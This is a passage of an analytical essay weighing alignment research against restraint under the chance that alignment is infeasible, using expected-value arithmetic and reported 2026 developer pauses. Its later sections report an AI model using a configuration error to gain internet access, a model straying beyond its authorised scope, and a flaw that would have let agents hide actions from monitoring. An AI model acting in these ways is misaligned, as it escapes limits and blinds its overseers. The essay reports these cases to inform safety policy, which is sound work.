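If the 15% in the three-branch example is a prior, the update changes the value of both kinds of work. Alignment research now removes 0.96 points instead of 1.05, assuming the easy and effort-dependent branches stay in the same proportion to each other. Restraint removes 0.90 points in the infeasible branch instead of 0.6. The two values become equal when the infeasible branch reaches about 24%, after roughly 19,300 researcher-years without success. For a field of 1,100 people growing 25% a year, that is a little over three years away.

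This comparison assumes that the two programmes cost the same, and it leaves out the benefits and drawbacks of restraint in the other branches. The result also depends heavily on the two guessed effects. If restraint lowered the chance of building the system by 2% instead of 5%, restraint would overtake research only when the probability of the infeasible branch reached about 44%.

A funder should split the budget between research and restraint rather than switch all of it at the point where the two are equal, because both probably have diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of spending removes 1.05 points of risk for research and 0.6 for restraint. The best split is in proportion to those numbers, because the last dollar spent on each then removes the same amount of risk. That gives 64% to research and 36% to restraint before the update, and 52% and 48% after it.

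The case for restraint also depends on why alignment is infeasible. *What would we do if alignment were futile?* considers the case in which researchers run out of time, and proposes both delay and much more research. Its guesses are that the world spent $100 million a year on alignment and that progress grows with the square root of spending. If so, raising spending to $2 billion a year would make research about 4.5 times as fast, and five years would achieve what would otherwise take 22. If no amount of research could succeed, the extra $1.9 billion a year would achieve nothing.

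The post's ideas for delay include persuading leading developers, tightening US export controls and using diplomatic pressure. One commenter objected that restricting hardware would push researchers to make their methods more efficient, which might speed up progress in the more dangerous direction. A modeller should subtract this effect from the 5%, though its size is unknown.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made a large shift of this kind. In its 2024 communications strategy, it says it now puts policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research. It wants the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide, and believes that nothing less will prevent catastrophe. A single organisation can reasonably specialise more than the whole field should, since others still fund alignment research.

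### Could safety work make the infeasible case worse?

In the model so far, alignment research has no effect if alignment is infeasible. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures could do harm in that case. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Refusing it is kinder, because she will break a few bones now instead of dying later in a fall from higher up.

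Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking a door, because neither increases the underlying danger.

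One of the three kinds of reply that Cappelen and colleagues consider comes from optimists, who reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. First, safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits their reliability. Second, near-perfect safety requires precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Third, even if AI strengthens safety and harm equally, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a brief lapse does more damage when AI is more powerful.

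Some optimism about preventing the failure can change this conclusion. Suppose a safety measure has a chance *s* of preventing the failure altogether, and otherwise multiplies the damage by *k*. It lowers the expected damage whenever (1 − *s*) × *k* is less than 1. A measure that would double the damage needs more than a 50% chance of preventing the failure, and one that would raise it tenfold needs more than a 90% chance. The argument is therefore stronger the more the damage can still grow. But an AI system that can already kill everyone can't kill more people by becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a maximum level of damage would limit their argument, but doubt that there is one, since an AI system could do worse things to people than kill them.

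A second group, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, accept that safety measures make the first failure worse but also consider everything that happens afterward. For instance, people might learn from a serious failure how to prevent the next one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. That doesn't follow if one fall changes whether people climb again, and Cappelen and colleagues admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a serious failure could end all climbing.

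Learning from failures could also support their conclusion, because a mild early failure may be enough of a warning. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after an incident with no reported deaths. But a commenter on *What would we do if alignment were futile?* expected governments to act only after a disaster on roughly the scale of 9/11. If that commenter is right, governments would learn little from small failures, and safety measures that prevent them would remove few useful warnings.

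Another holist reply applies when the final disaster is certain whatever anyone does. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack to succeed will then be much bigger. Cappelen and colleagues agree that such cases are complicated, but reply that nobody can be sure of a final AI disaster, and that fewer accidents along the way might attract more funding and make the disaster come sooner.

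The third kind of reply is mitigation, which means limiting the damage instead of preventing the failure. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral, but worry that mitigation could make the time of failure less predictable. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely in year 1 or year 9, the average time is unchanged but the average damage is 41 units. They concede that some measures both prevent failure and limit its damage, as handles fixed to a rock face can both prevent and soften a climber's fall, and that such measures could be well worth providing.

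Their first premise is easier to accept than it may sound, because they count any event that directly kills 10,000 people as a failure. Someone could be certain that AI will cause such a failure and still think that researchers will go on to solve alignment.

In the three-branch example, the argument applies most clearly to the infeasible branch. Suppose alignment research fixes the visible faults of weaker systems there, so people miss warnings that would have made them stop. Research is still worthwhile overall if:

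P(effort-dependent) × fall in risk there > P(infeasible) × rise in risk there

The programme lowers the risk in the effort-dependent branch from 30% to 27%, which reduces the overall risk by 1.05 percentage points. It would do more harm than good only if it raised the risk in the infeasible branch from 80% to more than 87%. People escape catastrophe in 20% of infeasible cases, so the programme would have to cause catastrophe in over a third of those. That seems unlikely for one programme, but it is possible for a whole field that makes AI look safe. If the infeasible branch has a probability of 22%, the 87% threshold falls to about 84%.

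A funder can reduce this harm by choosing research that makes dangerous behaviour easier to see. Better methods for detecting deception help in the effort-dependent branch and provide more warnings in the infeasible one. Training that removes only the visible signs of a problem is more likely to have the effect Cappelen and colleagues describe.

### Planning only for the cases one can affect

Some people advise ignoring the case in which alignment is infeasible since, they argue, alignment researchers can't change what happens in it. Anthropic expects safety research to matter most in intermediate scenarios, but it also wants to use its research to raise the alarm in pessimistic ones.

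The advice works well for choosing between two alignment projects that affect only the effort-dependent branch. A project that removes 10% of the risk there is better than one that removes 8%, however likely the infeasible branch is. But the advice works badly for deciding how much alignment research is worth. Someone who assumes that effort matters will value the programme at 3 points, the fall in risk within the effort-dependent branch, when the correct figure is 1.05. That error could change a comparison with restraint or with global health.

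Yudkowsky warned in a 2022 essay about "dying with dignity" that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet another discouraging claim, they reason that they are doomed if it is true and may as well assume it is false. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of about 0.2%. He also thought such plans are often harmful, because their supporters answer every objection by saying that everyone will die otherwise.

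*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to that essay, proposes an idea from card games instead. An "out" is a card that would let a losing player win, and a good player plans around drawing one even when that is unlikely. The reply distinguishes unlikely things that are comfortable to assume from things that must go right for humanity to survive. Any workable plan probably needs several things to go right, so a person can sensibly work on one of them while doubting that the others will happen.

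Both positions can be right if the modeller keeps the low probabilities in the calculation. Suppose survival requires four independent conditions, each with a 30% chance of being met, so the chance of survival is 0.81%. A project that raises one of those chances from 30% to 40% raises the chance of survival to 1.08%. That gain of 0.27 percentage points may be well worth funding. But a modeller who assumes the other three conditions will be met will estimate the gain at 10 points, which is 37 times too high.

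Some commenters on the reply thought the comparison with card games was dangerous, because a player knows which cards are in the deck and nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. People who believe they have found the only way may accept serious harm to pursue it. Suppose a drastic scheme would lower the risk by 3 points in the infeasible branch but raise it by 1 point in each of the other two. The scheme would raise the total risk by 0.4 points, but someone sure that alignment is infeasible would count only the 3-point reduction. A modeller can catch this error by estimating the effect of every action in all three branches.

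Yudkowsky also proposed measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that each doubling of the odds counts equally. This may help people stay motivated when survival looks very unlikely, but an expected-value model has to measure progress in percentage points. Doubling the odds raises a 1% chance of survival by about 1 point and a 50% chance by nearly 17 points. A funder who treated the two doublings as equally valuable would spend far too much on the nearly hopeless case.

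### Would developers stop?

The 30% chance that developers would stop after a proof is a guess, since none of them has faced one. Their conduct in 2026 provides some evidence. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other on 12 September. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

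The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

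*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

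These decisions show that developers will make some sacrifices for safety. OpenAI said that its pause had hurt its competitive position. But both companies stopped for only weeks, to fix problems they believed they could fix. In the infeasible branch there is no fix, so developers would have to give up the product for good. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, though the company said it would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. An extension would be better evidence than the original six weeks, because it would show that the company keeps to a condition even when meeting it takes longer than planned.

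Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Such a rule gives little protection if alignment is infeasible, because a close competitor then makes stopping both harder and more important.

In an essay published the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control by creating it. *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese version of the UA.News article, reports this and notes that the essay does not say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If a company faces no penalty for breaking a promise to stop, the promise is weak evidence of what it would do when stopping threatened its survival.

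Developers also have to notice the danger before they can stop. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluated OpenAI's internal systems, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

Investors' reaction is limited evidence of what a longer stop would cost. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 16% on the day it announced the delay. A broker also recommended the shares that day, and they joined a major index, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. Investors may also have expected the delay to be short. According to Yahoo Finance, as cited by UA.News, an extension could affect the company in the second half of 2027.

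Finally, if alignment is infeasible, stopping works only if every capable developer stops. If each of five developers independently has an 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all five stop is 33%, close to the 30% in the example. With ten developers, it is 11%. Developers could improve these odds by agreeing to stop together, but competition law may treat such an agreement as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

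Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that only a law can ensure that companies comply widely. He proposes that regulators should be able to forbid training models above a certain capability without suitable safeguards. If alignment is infeasible, no safeguards would ever be suitable, so the rule, if enforced, would permanently ban training those models. An American law alone would not bind developers elsewhere. If a law and matching rules abroad raised the chance of a lasting stop from 30% to 60%, the search for a proof would be worth 0.72 points instead of 0.36.
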